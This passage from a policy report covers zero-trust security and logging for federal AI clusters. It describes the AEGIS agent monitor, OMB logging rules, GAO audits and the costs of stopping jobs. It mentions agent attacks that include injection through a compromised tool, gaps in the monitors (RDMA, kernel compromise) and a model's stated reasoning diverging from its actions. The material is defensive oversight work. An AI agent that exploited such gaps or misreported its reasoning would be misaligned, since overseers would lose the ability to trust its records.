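On each node, a monitor records when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, makes connections and starts programs. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the report with the profile. The verifier also looks for one agent reading from a place where another has just written. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend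 it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested the working system on one 256-core server. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected every run, typically after half a second. That figure mostly reflects the reporting interval, because each attack began about halfway through it. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. The agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them, but these were small test attacks. At 10 gigabits per second, an agent could send 625 megabytes in half a second, so a limit on outbound bandwidth would still be useful.

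The verifier used about 0.04 per cent of the processor's time at the one-second setting. The monitor can add more overhead. In tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24 per cent longer and reading took 28 per cent longer. Li and colleagues call these worst-case figures. In a simulation of mixed work, the overhead rose from 1.1 per cent with 10 agents to 4 per cent with 500.

The attacks were also replayed in a controlled simulation against simpler defences built for comparison. Network leak detection, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and analysing each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but only with every component switched on. Without its list of known injection patterns, which is off by default, it missed the attack that used a compromised tool.

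AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. If the actions were independent, a system that wrongly flags 7 per cent of harmless actions would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no alarms in this test. Since a false alarm could suspend a long job, a centre should first run a system like AEGIS in a mode that only reports violations.

Li and colleagues did not test AEGIS on a real cluster with many nodes, and they say its single central verifier is not yet suitable for thousands of nodes. The design also relies on a sound kernel, so it offers no protection against an intruder with full control of the node. RDMA may be another gap, because its transfers would not appear among the file and network requests that the monitor records.

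AEGIS also cannot flag a harmful action that its profile allows. It would miss a confidential price in an authorised summary, for example, and a profile inferred by a language model could allow too much. Li and colleagues recommend that people review the profiles for sensitive work. Ordinary file permissions already let a centre reduce the risk by giving each agent its own Linux account with access to a single project.

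## Logging, monitoring and cutting off access

A monitor such as AEGIS protects a cluster only if its reports arrive in time for a person or a program to act on them. Other zero-trust controls also depend on timely reports. An account or laptop may be sound when a session begins, so the policy decision point must be notified quickly if an agency then disables the account or the laptop picks up malware. A thief with a fast connection can copy a large model in under half an hour, so a storage log that arrives an hour late cannot prevent the theft.

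Investigators need the same records for much longer. After the SolarWinds intrusion, several agencies lacked the logs to work out what had happened, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The intruders may have been active for seven to nine months before anyone noticed, so some of the evidence could have been that old.

### What M-21-31 required

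OMB responded in August 2021 by issuing *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, known as M-21-31. The memorandum ranked types of log from 0, the most useful for detecting threats, to 3. Agencies had one year to start keeping logs ranked 0 and two years, until August 2023, to keep all four ranks.

Agencies had to keep almost every type of log for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper cold storage. For example, they had to keep records of changes to a spam filter's dictionary for as long as records of administrators' actions. They had to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours.

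The list also included the text of requests to web applications and the applications' responses. An inference service that receives prompts over HTTP is a web application, so under a literal reading agencies would have had to keep prompts and answers for 30 months. OMB told agencies to encrypt this material and watch for its misuse. At the highest tier, agencies also had to automate parts of their incident response and analyse the behaviour of all accounts, including those used by programs.

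### What M-26-14 requires, and by when

OMB cancelled M-21-31 on 22 May 2026 and replaced it with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). OMB credited the old memorandum with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but said that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

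Under M-26-14, agencies should set priorities according to risk, both to detect and respond to suspicious activity as it happens and to hunt for intruders and reconstruct what they did. They must keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. They may store logs in several places if the agency's main security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, can readily use them.

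The memorandum excludes national security systems and those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It covers systems that third parties run for a civilian agency, which would include a contractor-operated supercomputer such as Frontier. It also covers industrial equipment, so a data centre's power and cooling controls need logs too.

OMB left the detail to CISA, whose Logging Reference Architecture came out on 20 August. CISA wrote it as guidance, but OMB says that agencies must adhere to it, which makes it more than advice. Each agency's logging plan was due on 18 November, as Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, reports. The later deadlines also run from the August date:

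| Level | Due | Equipment in the central inventory | Equipment with usable logs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December 2026 | 70% | 50% | Retrievable for 6 months |
| 2 | 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80% | Retrievable for 12 months |
| 3 | 6 July 2027 | 90% | 90% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 |
| 4 | No date | 95% | 95% | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |

A system's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any measure, including log coverage, alerts and log protection. If a cluster has 2,000 compute nodes and 100 other machines, and the compute nodes send no logs, its coverage is under 5 per cent and the whole system stays at level 0. However, coverage counts only the logs that the agency's own plan requires, so the agency can require a few important records from each compute node instead of the full set that an office server sends.

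Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, points out that level 3 in the table requires only three months of searchable logs, while the memorandum's general minimum is six. He advises agencies to design for six. OMB set no separate date for reaching that minimum, so an agency could meet every dated level and still fall short of it.

Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, argues in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* that cancelling the old rules before CISA had written the new guide gave agencies a reason to neglect logging for six months or more. The first maturity deadline falls 210 days after the cancellation, which supports his complaint. But Hemant Baidwan, a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, told MeriTalk that the change was a "practical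 reset" that his counterparts had long wanted.

The shorter retention can also make investigations harder. In a case like SolarWinds, records of the first entry could already have left the searchable store, and investigators would have to retrieve them. If an intruder stayed hidden for 18 months, the agency might already have deleted the evidence.

### What an AI cluster should record

OMB lists eleven activities that the logs must support, such as establishing which identity performed an operation, which files it read or destroyed, and how much data an incident affected. The list does not mention accelerators or models. Applied to an AI cluster, it could lead to these records:

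| Event | What to record | What it can tell an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, credential, device, address and result | Whose account an intruder used |
| Job submission | Submitter, project, hash of the program, nodes and workload identity | Who started the job |
| Opening a weight file or checkpoint | Job or person, file, and bytes read | Who read the model, and how much of it |
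| Attestation | Device serial number, measurements and result | When a node last passed, and with which firmware |
| Fabric change | Who made it, the partition, and nodes added or removed | Whether two tenants' machines could reach each other |
| Inference request | User, application, model version, token counts and filter results | Who made unusually heavy use of the model |
| Agent's tool call | Agent, user, tool, parameters, permission and result | What the agent did, and in what order |

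The records are far more useful if they share a job number and an accurate clock. If a large file leaves the cluster at 3 a.m., an analyst can then trace it to a job, to that job's submission, and to a login from an unfamiliar laptop.

Centres should record tool calls at the enforcement point, outside the agent's control. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* also recommends logging how the model reached its decision. This can help explain an odd action, but a model's written reasoning may not match what it did, so the tool-call record is better evidence.

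Logging every read of training data would be excessive. If each of 2,000 nodes reads 100 files a second and each log entry takes 200 bytes, the log grows by about 3.5 terabytes a day. Weight and checkpoint files are fewer and more sensitive, so it makes sense to log each time one is opened and keep only totals for ordinary training data.

The logs must also leave the node quickly, because an intruder with full control of a machine can alter whatever it stores. M-21-31 told agencies to raise an alert when logging stopped unexpectedly, which is still good practice. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* quotes CISA's description of logging as "a security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection". A separate team should run the log store so that cluster administrators cannot delete the record of their own actions.

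### What the records miss

Ordinary logs show little of what happens on the compute fabric. A centre can record which programs opened an RDMA connection, and the network cards can count the bytes transferred. But individual reads and writes bypass the operating system, so a log might show that one node received 40 gigabytes from another without showing whether the data was corrections or stolen weights. A byte count that is unusual for the job may still be worth investigating.

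Confidential computing hides a job's activity from the host, so any detailed log has to come from attested software inside the protected area. But if that software writes prompts to an unencrypted log, the administrator can read what the hardware was supposed to hide. The software should encrypt the log with a key that only the security team holds.

Even on an unprotected node, one log entry can cover weeks of activity. When a researcher types a single command to start a long training program, the log records which program ran but not what each line of it did. A few lines that copy weights into an output file look like any other write to disk.

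### Ten million prompts a day

If an inference service handles ten million requests a day and logs 2 kilobytes of metadata for each, such as the user, the time and the model, it produces 20 gigabytes of logs a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year. Keeping the full text as well might take 20 kilobytes per request, or 200 gigabytes a day and 73 terabytes a year.

An AI data centre can easily store either amount. Searching the logs costs more than storing them, because many security-analysis services charge by the gigabyte they take in. At an assumed $4 per gigabyte, the metadata would cost about $29,000 a year and the full text $292,000.

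Published advice conflicts on whether logs should include the text of prompts and outputs. *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, recommends logging metadata without the text by default. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security controls, calls for logging the exact input and output. Neither recommendation is binding on agencies. Barmettler reports that CISA tells agencies in its guide to log users' prompts, the model's standing instructions, its outputs and agents' actions. If his reading is right, federal guidance is closer to HITRUST's position, though his company sells services to help agencies comply.

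Incident response is a good reason to keep the text of prompts and answers. Metadata might show that a thief used a stolen account to ask a benefits model 400 questions, but not whose records appeared in the answers. The agency would then struggle to determine what data the incident affected, as OMB requires, or whom to warn. OWASP's list includes a hash of each input, which an investigator can use to check whether someone submitted a particular known text, but not to recover an unknown prompt.

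A full-text log brings together material that the agency's access rules keep apart. Prompts and answers may contain medical details, legal advice, confidential bids or passages the service retrieved for only one user. An analyst who can search the log can read all of it, and so can an intruder who steals the analyst's account. If somebody pastes a classified paragraph into an unclassified service, the log and its backups will contain it too. After a suspected breach, CISA and the FBI can also ask for the logs, subject to legal limits.

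A sensible compromise is to keep metadata in the main log and put the text in a separate encrypted store, after removing account numbers and passwords. Two people would have to approve each search of the text. Keeping the text for only 30 days would limit the store to 6 terabytes and reduce what a thief could take. But OMB's six-month and one-year minimums for retained logs make no exception for prompts, so an agency's logging plan would need to settle whether the minimums cover the text. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends keeping logs available for analysis for 90 to 180 days, and the lower end of that range would also be too short.

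### GAO's findings on cloud monitoring

An agency that buys a model as a cloud service depends on the provider for many of these records. In June 2026 GAO reported on two cloud systems at each of four agencies: the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA), and the Small Business Administration (SBA). It examined continuous monitoring, incident response and recovery, and service level agreements, which set out the performance a provider must deliver.

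GAO found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight systems. Most had written a plan, but they did not always review the security reports from providers. Five systems had complete service agreements, but the agreements for the other three did not consistently define how the agency would measure performance or enforce the terms. Three of the four agencies had not fully documented their incident response and recovery procedures, and only three systems met all the criteria.

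GAO made 12 recommendations to State, VA and SBA, including collecting and reviewing audit logs (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). VA agreed, State neither agreed nor disagreed, and SBA did not comment.

GAO did not name the systems it reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them ran AI models. It also chose a small sample that cannot represent the whole government, but a 2023 GAO review of four other agencies had found similar gaps in monitoring. An agency buying a model service should specify in the contract which logs it will receive and how soon, and assign somebody to read them.

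### The price of stopping a job by mistake

M-26-14 requires automated alerts but does not tell agencies to cut off access automatically. Automatic cutoff could help protect an AI cluster because a person may take half an hour to read an alert, by which time the model weights could have been stolen. But acting on a false alert is expensive. At an assumed $2 per accelerator per hour, stopping a job on 16,000 accelerators for one hour wastes $32,000. One such mistake a day over a 60-day run wastes $1.92 million, about 4 per cent of the run's computing cost.

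A monitor can easily produce that many mistakes. If it checks each of 2,000 nodes once a second, it makes 172.8 million checks a day. Even if only one check in a million raised a false alarm, the monitor would raise about 173 a day. If each one stopped the job for an hour, the job would hardly run at all.

If *p* is the chance that an alarm is genuine, *L* the loss that stopping the job would prevent and *C* the cost of the stop, then stopping makes sense when

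*pL* > *C*

If theft of the weights would cost $100 million and *C* is $32,000, stopping is worthwhile even when only one alarm in 3,000 is genuine. For an incident that would cost $100,000, about one alarm in three would have to be genuine. Both figures assume that no cheaper response would prevent the loss, though often one would.

### Gentler ways to cut off access

The least disruptive response is to block new access. The centre refuses new logins from the suspect account, stops renewing the job's certificates and denies the job further files. A false alarm does little harm if staff clear it within minutes, but a job that needs fresh data will eventually stall. The job also keeps any weights it has already loaded.

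A training job rarely needs to contact the outside world, so an analyst can freeze its outbound traffic and investigate while the job continues. The freeze does not prevent sabotage inside the cluster, such as altering the weights. It is also unsuitable for a whole inference service, because the service's answers are outbound traffic. At ten million requests a day, a one-hour freeze would leave about 417,000 requests unanswered, so the centre should block only the suspect user or application where it can.

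If the job has to stop, it should normally save a checkpoint first. With hourly checkpoints, an immediate stop loses half an hour of work on average, worth another $16,000. Saving a checkpoint might take five minutes, during which an intruder with a 10-gigabit connection could send out 375 gigabytes, so the centre should freeze outbound traffic before the save begins. It should also keep the earlier checkpoints, because the intruder may have tampered with the new one.

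An immediate stop is justified when the damage is spreading and cannot be undone, for example when a job starts deleting checkpoints or rewriting firmware. If only one node appears to be affected, replacing it with a checked spare is cheaper than restarting the whole job. A ten-minute restart costs about $5,300, plus any work lost since the last checkpoint.

These differences suggest letting a program freeze a training job's outbound traffic by itself, since staff can reverse the freeze with little disruption. Stopping the job should usually need a person's approval. According to Help Net Security, CISA says people should review an AI tool's actions when they have material operational consequences. Halting a 60-day run would clearly have such consequences.

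Automatic stops also give an attacker a way to disrupt the cluster, because anyone who learns what triggers them can cause stops repeatedly. A centre can limit this by allowing only one automatic stop a day and sending later alarms to an on-call engineer. That engineer needs the authority to stop the job without first finding its owner.

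## How far agencies have got and what holds them back

More than two years after the deadline in M-22-09, published figures on large agencies' progress range from 23 to 90 per cent because auditors and officials count different things. On 18 November 2026 GAO published one audit of agencies' zero-trust plans and another of their data centres. The next day a CISA official gave a much more favourable account.

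### GAO's audit of zero-trust plans

GAO compared the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected OMB and NIST guidance on zero trust and on planning IT projects, and interviewed agency officials. This method can show whether an agency has worked out what it needs to do, but not whether its systems are harder to attack.

As of August 2026, five agencies had addressed all of the selected guidance: the Social Security Administration, GSA, and the Departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA). GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17. Thirteen of those agencies agreed, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

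Almost all the agencies had a zero-trust plan. According to FedScoop, 20 had fully developed one, NASA's met only part of the guidance, and Health and Human Services (HHS) had no department-wide plan. Most of the gaps were in the plans' details. Some agencies had not fully identified the users and machines their plans had to cover, or had not documented who was responsible for the work.

OMB expects agencies to document the maturity of their high-value assets and high-impact systems. Thirteen agencies had done so fully, six partly, and three not at all. Without this information, an agency's leaders cannot easily tell which of their most important systems need money first.

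The total of 17 treats small and large gaps alike. The Departments of Energy and Education each received one recommendation, while HHS received six.

### The Energy Department's unidentified actors

The one gap GAO found in the Energy Department's plan was that it did not fully identify the actors in the department's IT environment. This matters for AI because the department's laboratories run Frontier, El Capitan and other large supercomputers. In NIST's guidance, actors can include both people and the accounts that programs use. On a supercomputer, they would include visiting researchers, administrators and unattended jobs. A policy decision point cannot properly evaluate a request if nobody knows whose account made it.

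The finding concerns the department's plan, and Oak Ridge may have complete records of who uses Frontier that headquarters lacks. But other reviews have found related problems. Edwards (2026), in *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program*, reports that the accounting firm KPMG found outdated contracts and no comprehensive inventory of the department's information systems. Some contractors were also assessing their security against outdated requirements, according to *DOE Faces AI and Cybersecurity Governance Challenges in FY 2026, OIG Says*, MeriTalk's account of a December 2025 report by the department's inspector general.

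M-22-09 applies to contractor-run laboratories through their contracts and the department's directives, so an operator whose contract still refers to older security rules may have no clear duty to follow the newer ones.

The department will also have more actors to identify. MeriTalk's *DOE's Bridget Carper Arnone*, an interview with a DOE technology official, reports that the department's suite of generative AI tools has grown from 1,000 users to about 22,000. Her team is considering AI agents for routine office tasks, and the department is still working out how to secure them.

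### GAO's audit of data centres

GAO's *Federal Data Centers* examines the requirements of M-25-03, which expired seven weeks before the audit came out. Auditors reviewed policies, procedures and plans at the 21 large agencies that reported having data centres, and interviewed officials. As of August 2026, no agency had fully addressed every requirement that applied to it. MeriTalk (2026) gives the results for each one:

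| Requirement | Agencies that fully addressed it |
|---|---|
| Make key decisions at agency level | 10 |
| Monitor operations with automated tools | 10 |
| Consider energy and water use when planning new sites | None of the five with new sites |
| Meet availability needs | 2 |
| Meet information and physical security requirements | 4 |

The security result covers both computers and buildings, so an agency with well-protected computers could fall short because of its building security. The result is also weak evidence about zero trust, which M-25-03 did not mention.

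GAO found that agencies' documents did not always support what the agencies had reported about their monitoring tools. Self-reports can still be informative, especially when an agency admits a weakness. In the CIO Council's *FDCEA Compliance Report* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security rated one of its data centres as fully compliant on physical security but said that some of its commercial co-location sites might not fully comply. An agency that puts AI servers in rented space could have the same problem, because it does not control the building.

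GAO made no recommendations to agencies because the requirements had already expired. It suggested that Congress consider renewing or replacing the law that set them, and noted that demand for computing, especially for AI, had grown since 2023.

### What CISA's 90 per cent measures

Greg Bird, a deputy associate director at CISA, said on 19 November that 90 per cent of large agencies and about 87 per cent of the rest of the government had begun implementing zero trust by September. He said the large agencies were "well on their way towards an optimal level of deployment" (MeriTalk, 2026).

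The first part of this claim is compatible with GAO's audit, because an agency can start work with an incomplete plan. Starting also requires little, since an agency that has installed EDR on its laptops has started even if its data centre still has one flat internal network. Ninety per cent of the 24 large agencies is 21.6, so the figure is either rounded or not a simple count of agencies.

The claim about an optimal level is harder to reconcile with GAO's audit. Nine of the 22 agencies audited had not fully documented the maturity of their most important systems, so they could hardly show that those systems were close to CISA's highest stage.

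Checks on specific settings also give a less favourable picture. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* reports an inspector general's finding that 88 of 102 civilian agencies had not adopted the safeguards required by a CISA directive on securing cloud applications by the June 2025 deadline. These safeguards include multi-factor login and limits on older login methods, both basic to zero trust. The result is 15 months older than Bird's figures, and some agencies may have missed only a few settings, but it shows that an agency that has started work on a control may still be far from finishing it.

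| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 20 of 22 agencies | They had fully developed a plan |
| 5 of 22 agencies | Their planning met all the guidance GAO selected |
| 90% of large agencies | They had begun implementation |
| 14 of 102 agencies | They had adopted required cloud safeguards on time |

None of these figures measures a reduction in risk. An agency could do well on all four and still let an intruder use a stolen account to reach its model weights, for example if its storage servers trust every compute node.

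### Progress at the Defense Department

Bird also said that 20 of 24 major defence IT programmes had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025, but this figure may count programmes that had only planned to. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed 24 defence business programmes and found that four had not developed plans to adopt zero trust by the 2027 deadline, which leaves 20 that had.

GAO's next assessment, in September 2026, covered 18 programmes with $10.29 billion in planned spending. Twelve reported that they were implementing zero trust at different levels, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs*. Another three said they planned to adopt it, and the remaining three had no reported plan about a year before the deadline. The programmes mostly handle business functions such as personnel, pay and health records, so the results are weak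 evidence about defence AI clusters.

By February 2025, the Defense Department's 58 components had completed 14 per cent of the target-level activities, according to the department's *'Zero Trust' Architecture Could Prevent Adversary Data Theft, Protect Warfighters* (2025). The department had published its strategy 28 months earlier and had 31 months left. To finish on time, it would have to complete activities about five and a half times as fast as it had until then. Progress may be uneven, though, because a component can have many activities under way and complete them together near the end.

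Colonel Gary Kipe, then chief of staff of the department's zero-trust office, thought it especially urgent to connect the components' identity systems and agree on common labels for data. Without this work, the operators of a cluster shared by several components would need a separate arrangement to recognise each component's users, and could not rely on labels to decide which datasets those users may open.

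### Old systems

Many federal systems are older than the login methods that zero trust relies on. Bird gave the Federal Aviation Administration's systems as an example. The 18 defence systems in GAO's 2026 assessment are 18 years old on average, and operating and maintaining them takes 74 per cent of the planned spending.

In HealthTech's *Zero Trust Strategies Help CMS, VA Improve Visibility and Control* (2026), VA official Spaeth explains that many of the department's older systems cannot easily support advanced authentication or continuous monitoring, so staff have to use the usual workaround of applying zero trust around them. For example, an agency can put a gateway in front of an old database and require a smart-card login there. The gateway blocks unauthorised users, but if it connects to the database through one shared account, the database cannot distinguish between users.

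The aviation agency is part of the Transportation Department, which, like VA, was one of five agencies that addressed all the guidance in GAO's zero-trust audit. An agency can therefore plan well and still have years of work ahead. GAO also found weaknesses in VA's cloud monitoring earlier in 2026, despite VA's planning result.

### Incomplete inventories

Agencies cannot protect machines they do not know about. GAO examined this problem in September 2026 for networked devices such as sensors, cameras and industrial controllers. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that 15 of 22 civilian agencies had an initial inventory two years after the deadline, up from three in December 2024. Seven agencies met all of OMB's inventory requirements.

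When the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) installed a new inventory system, it found more than 160 devices that the old one had not reported. NASA met all the requirements, but its officials knew of no tool that could reliably distinguish ordinary computers from sensors and industrial equipment. They also warned that tools that actively query devices can disrupt sensitive systems.

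Data inventories can be incomplete too. The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development found that the department had no automated way to inventory or categorise its data, which limited its knowledge of where it held personal information. An agency in that position would struggle to determine which records had been used to train a model.

CDM, the CISA programme for finding and monitoring equipment, has only partly helped. In a separate GAO review, officials from 21 of 23 agencies said they had not fully implemented CDM's network-security and data-protection capabilities. Officials at seven agencies said staff had to correct reports by hand because the data was poor. A policy decision point that uses the same data could refuse a healthy machine or admit one with missing patches.

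### Federated departments

HHS is the clearest case of a department whose structure makes central planning difficult. Its officials told GAO that, as a large federated agency, HHS tracks zero trust across its many components instead of developing one plan. This is reasonable for such different organisations, since a health insurer and a research institute do not need the same systems.

Some of its components have made progress on their own. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) is combining separate identity systems and collecting its security logs centrally, according to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Strategies Help Federal Agencies Improve Visibility and Control* (2026). FedTech belongs to CDW, a technology reseller that has an interest in favourable accounts because it profits from such projects. The article still describes one change as difficult, which was replacing the broad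 network access CMS developers were used to with access to particular applications or network segments.

But separate projects do not settle who is responsible for connections between HHS components. If a CMS analyst uses a model on a cluster that another component runs, the two need to agree on how to verify the analyst, what their data labels mean, and who may cut off access during an attack. GAO recommended that HHS document a department-wide plan that assigns roles and responsibilities.

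The Energy Department has a similar problem. Officials told its inspector general that the division of authority between individual sites and the chief information officer was unclear, and that sites had adopted local solutions instead of department-wide ones. Local control can work well for a supercomputer, because its staff know the hardware far better than headquarters does, but it works less well when three laboratories must cancel a researcher's access on the same day.

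### Staff

GAO's zero-trust audit lists limited staffing among agencies' reasons for not fully addressing the guidance. In the audit of networked devices, Justice Department officials blamed staff turnover for delays in maintaining their inventory. An agency can hire a contractor to build an inventory, but it still needs people who know why each machine is there and what would stop working without it.

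Bird acknowledged that departures in recent years had reduced CISA's ability to support other agencies, though he said staffing had begun to recover.

Alex Hornberger, an official at the Defense Information Systems Agency, doubts that hiring can solve the problem. MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* reports that he wants to automate routine security work and cut the number of zero-trust activities that programme offices must prioritise to between eight and ten. The department's target level contains 91. A well-chosen short list would let a small team finish the most useful work first, but one drawn up for business systems might leave out checks on an AI cluster's accelerator firmware.

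### Money

Zero trust requires agencies to buy new tools while keeping old systems running. Officials told the Energy Department's inspector general that cybersecurity requirements were often underfunded, and that sites resisted what they saw as "unfunded mandates". Partly because of this resistance, sites adopted local solutions, which made the department harder to coordinate.

Agencies can seek funding from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for government IT projects. The fund's page *Securing public health information with mature zero trust* describes how it helped the HHS inspector general's office set up a security centre that monitors the office's systems around the clock. The agency has to keep paying staff to run such a centre long after the initial project ends.

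Bird argued that agencies can do a lot with tools they already own. They could remove unused accounts, narrow permissions and close unnecessary network connections without buying anything, although staff would need time to find out which connections are unnecessary. Adding hardware encryption or replacing a system that cannot identify its users requires new funding.

### Products that do not work together

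A zero-trust decision may need evidence from an identity system, an inventory, an EDR tool and a network gateway, often from four different suppliers. If the EDR tool reports a laptop as infected in a form that the policy decision point cannot read, the laptop keeps its access. According to MeriTalk, GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) examined how 24 large agencies buy cloud services, and 11 reported difficulty getting products from several suppliers to work together. Officials quoted in Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of 'zero trust' cyber upgrades* said that no single supplier can provide a complete architecture, and urged companies to make their products easier to combine.

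NIST has shown in a laboratory that zero-trust systems can be built from commercial products. NIST and 24 technology companies built 19 example systems and tested how they handled requests from office staff, remote workers and others. The final version of NIST's practice guide, SP 1800-35, published in June 2025, describes the configurations, so an agency can copy parts of a working design.

The guide is good evidence that the architecture works technically, but weaker evidence that an ordinary agency can build it. Vendors helped install their own products, and the laboratory did not have to keep millions of benefit payments running during the change. The builds show how a user can reach an application through a policy enforcement point, but they do not represent a training cluster, where thousands of accelerators exchange data over RDMA.

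### Weak enforcement

The inspector general's audit of the cloud directive concluded that CISA can write policies and assess agencies' compliance, but has no legal power to enforce its directives. Most agencies missed the final deadline even though CISA had offered training and hands-on help, contacted the leaders of agencies that fell behind, and reported missed deadlines to OMB.

OMB has more influence because it reviews agencies' budgets, but it has not always kept its guidance current. GAO found that OMB had issued no guidance on device inventories for fiscal 2026. Bird's more favourable figures show that agencies act even without penalties, though they may choose the easiest work first, which on an AI cluster usually means the login nodes rather than the compute fabric.

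### Which obstacles change in an AI cluster

GAO's audits do not separate AI clusters from other systems, so any comparison has to be based on how clusters work. Age is much less of a problem in a new cluster, where an agency can require suppliers to provide accelerators and network cards that support attestation, and can plan separate management networks before installation. Adding these features later might mean replacing thousands of parts.

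New hardware can still run software with outdated security assumptions. Slurm's shared key, and file systems that trust the requesting machine, date from when research clusters were smaller and more closed. A centre that copies its previous supercomputer's configuration will copy these weaknesses too. The best time to change them is before researchers have written years of scripts that depend on them.

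An inventory is easier to start than in an office, because the centre has a purchase record for every server. It is harder to keep accurate, because each server contains many devices with their own firmware and technicians constantly replace failed parts. The inventory must also cover the pumps and power controllers around the cluster, which are industrial equipment of the kind that NASA's officials find difficult to identify and risky to scan.

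Shared responsibility is often a greater problem. A national laboratory's cluster may have a federal owner, a contractor that operates it and university researchers who use it. Each institution may keep its own records of the same person. An agency that builds a cluster only for its own staff avoids most of this difficulty but loses the advantage of sharing expensive machines.

Staff shortages are also likely to be worse. The centre needs people who understand both security rules and the compute fabric, and private AI companies want to hire the same people. A small team may have to rely heavily on its supplier. Integration can be easier if one company provides the accelerators, network cards and management software, but the agency then depends on that company for updates and for evidence about the agency's own machines.

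Security costs shift from buying tools to losing computing time. If encryption slows a 60-day run on 16,000 accelerators by 1 per cent, the lost time is worth about $460,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour. That is small compared with the run's $46 million computing cost, but the research team bears the loss while the security office is credited with the protection. An agency should decide who will bear this cost before it buys the cluster.

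### Does zero trust reduce breaches?

Little direct evidence shows that adopting zero trust as a whole makes breaches less frequent. Researchers cannot randomly assign agencies to adopt or avoid it, and serious breaches are too rare for simple comparisons. Suppose a large agency has a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach each year and zero trust halves it. A study comparing agencies with and without zero trust would need about 430 agency-years of data in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. With 12 agencies in each group, that would take about 36 years.

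Better monitoring also distorts the comparison, because an agency that improves its logs may discover intrusions it would previously have missed. Its breach count could then rise while its security improves.

Surveys suggest that zero trust reduces the cost of breaches but cannot establish that it does. In its 2021 *Cost of a Data Breach* report, IBM put the average cost of a breach at $3.28 million for organisations with mature zero trust and $5.04 million for those without it. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a breach, so the figures cannot show whether zero trust prevents breaches. Organisations with mature zero trust may also have had larger security teams or better backups, which could explain their lower costs. IBM sells security services, which is another reason for caution.

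The evidence for phishing-resistant login is stronger. In August 2022 the technology companies Twilio and Cloudflare disclosed similar attacks, in which staff received text messages leading to fake login pages and some employees at each company entered their passwords. The attackers got into Twilio's systems and reached customer data, but they could not log in to Cloudflare's with passwords alone because it required hardware security keys. This is only one pair of companies, and Cloudflare sells zero-trust services, but the outcome fits the way the keys work, since they cannot be used to sign in at the wrong web address.

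The mechanism of microsegmentation is similarly clear, because an intruder cannot attack a server through a connection that the network blocks. The benefit depends on complete rules, since one forgotten backup server with access to every zone could undo much of it. FedTech quotes Jason Garbis, of the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, as saying that blocking connections by default also leaves security teams with much less unexpected activity to investigate. An agency could check this by comparing alert counts before and after the change.

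Realistic attack tests can provide better evidence than waiting for breaches. Bird urged agencies to prove their controls work, and to judge themselves by how little an intruder can do and how quickly they can contain the attack. But testing capacity is limited. The Defense Department had only two approved zero-trust assessment teams when GAO reported in September. Hornberger warns that scheduled tests can turn into compliance drills, which show only how secure an agency is on the day it prepared for.

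A centre could give testers a researcher's account and full control of one compute node on an AI cluster for two days. It would record how many other nodes they took over, which projects' files they opened, whether they reached any model weights and how long the security team took to notice. The centre could then replace the shared key, put each job in its own partition and repeat the test without announcing the date. If the testers reached 2,000 nodes the first time and only the 16 nodes of their own job the second, the centre would have good evidence that the changes contain an intruder. The test would measure the spread that zero trust is meant to prevent, but not how often real attackers get that first node.
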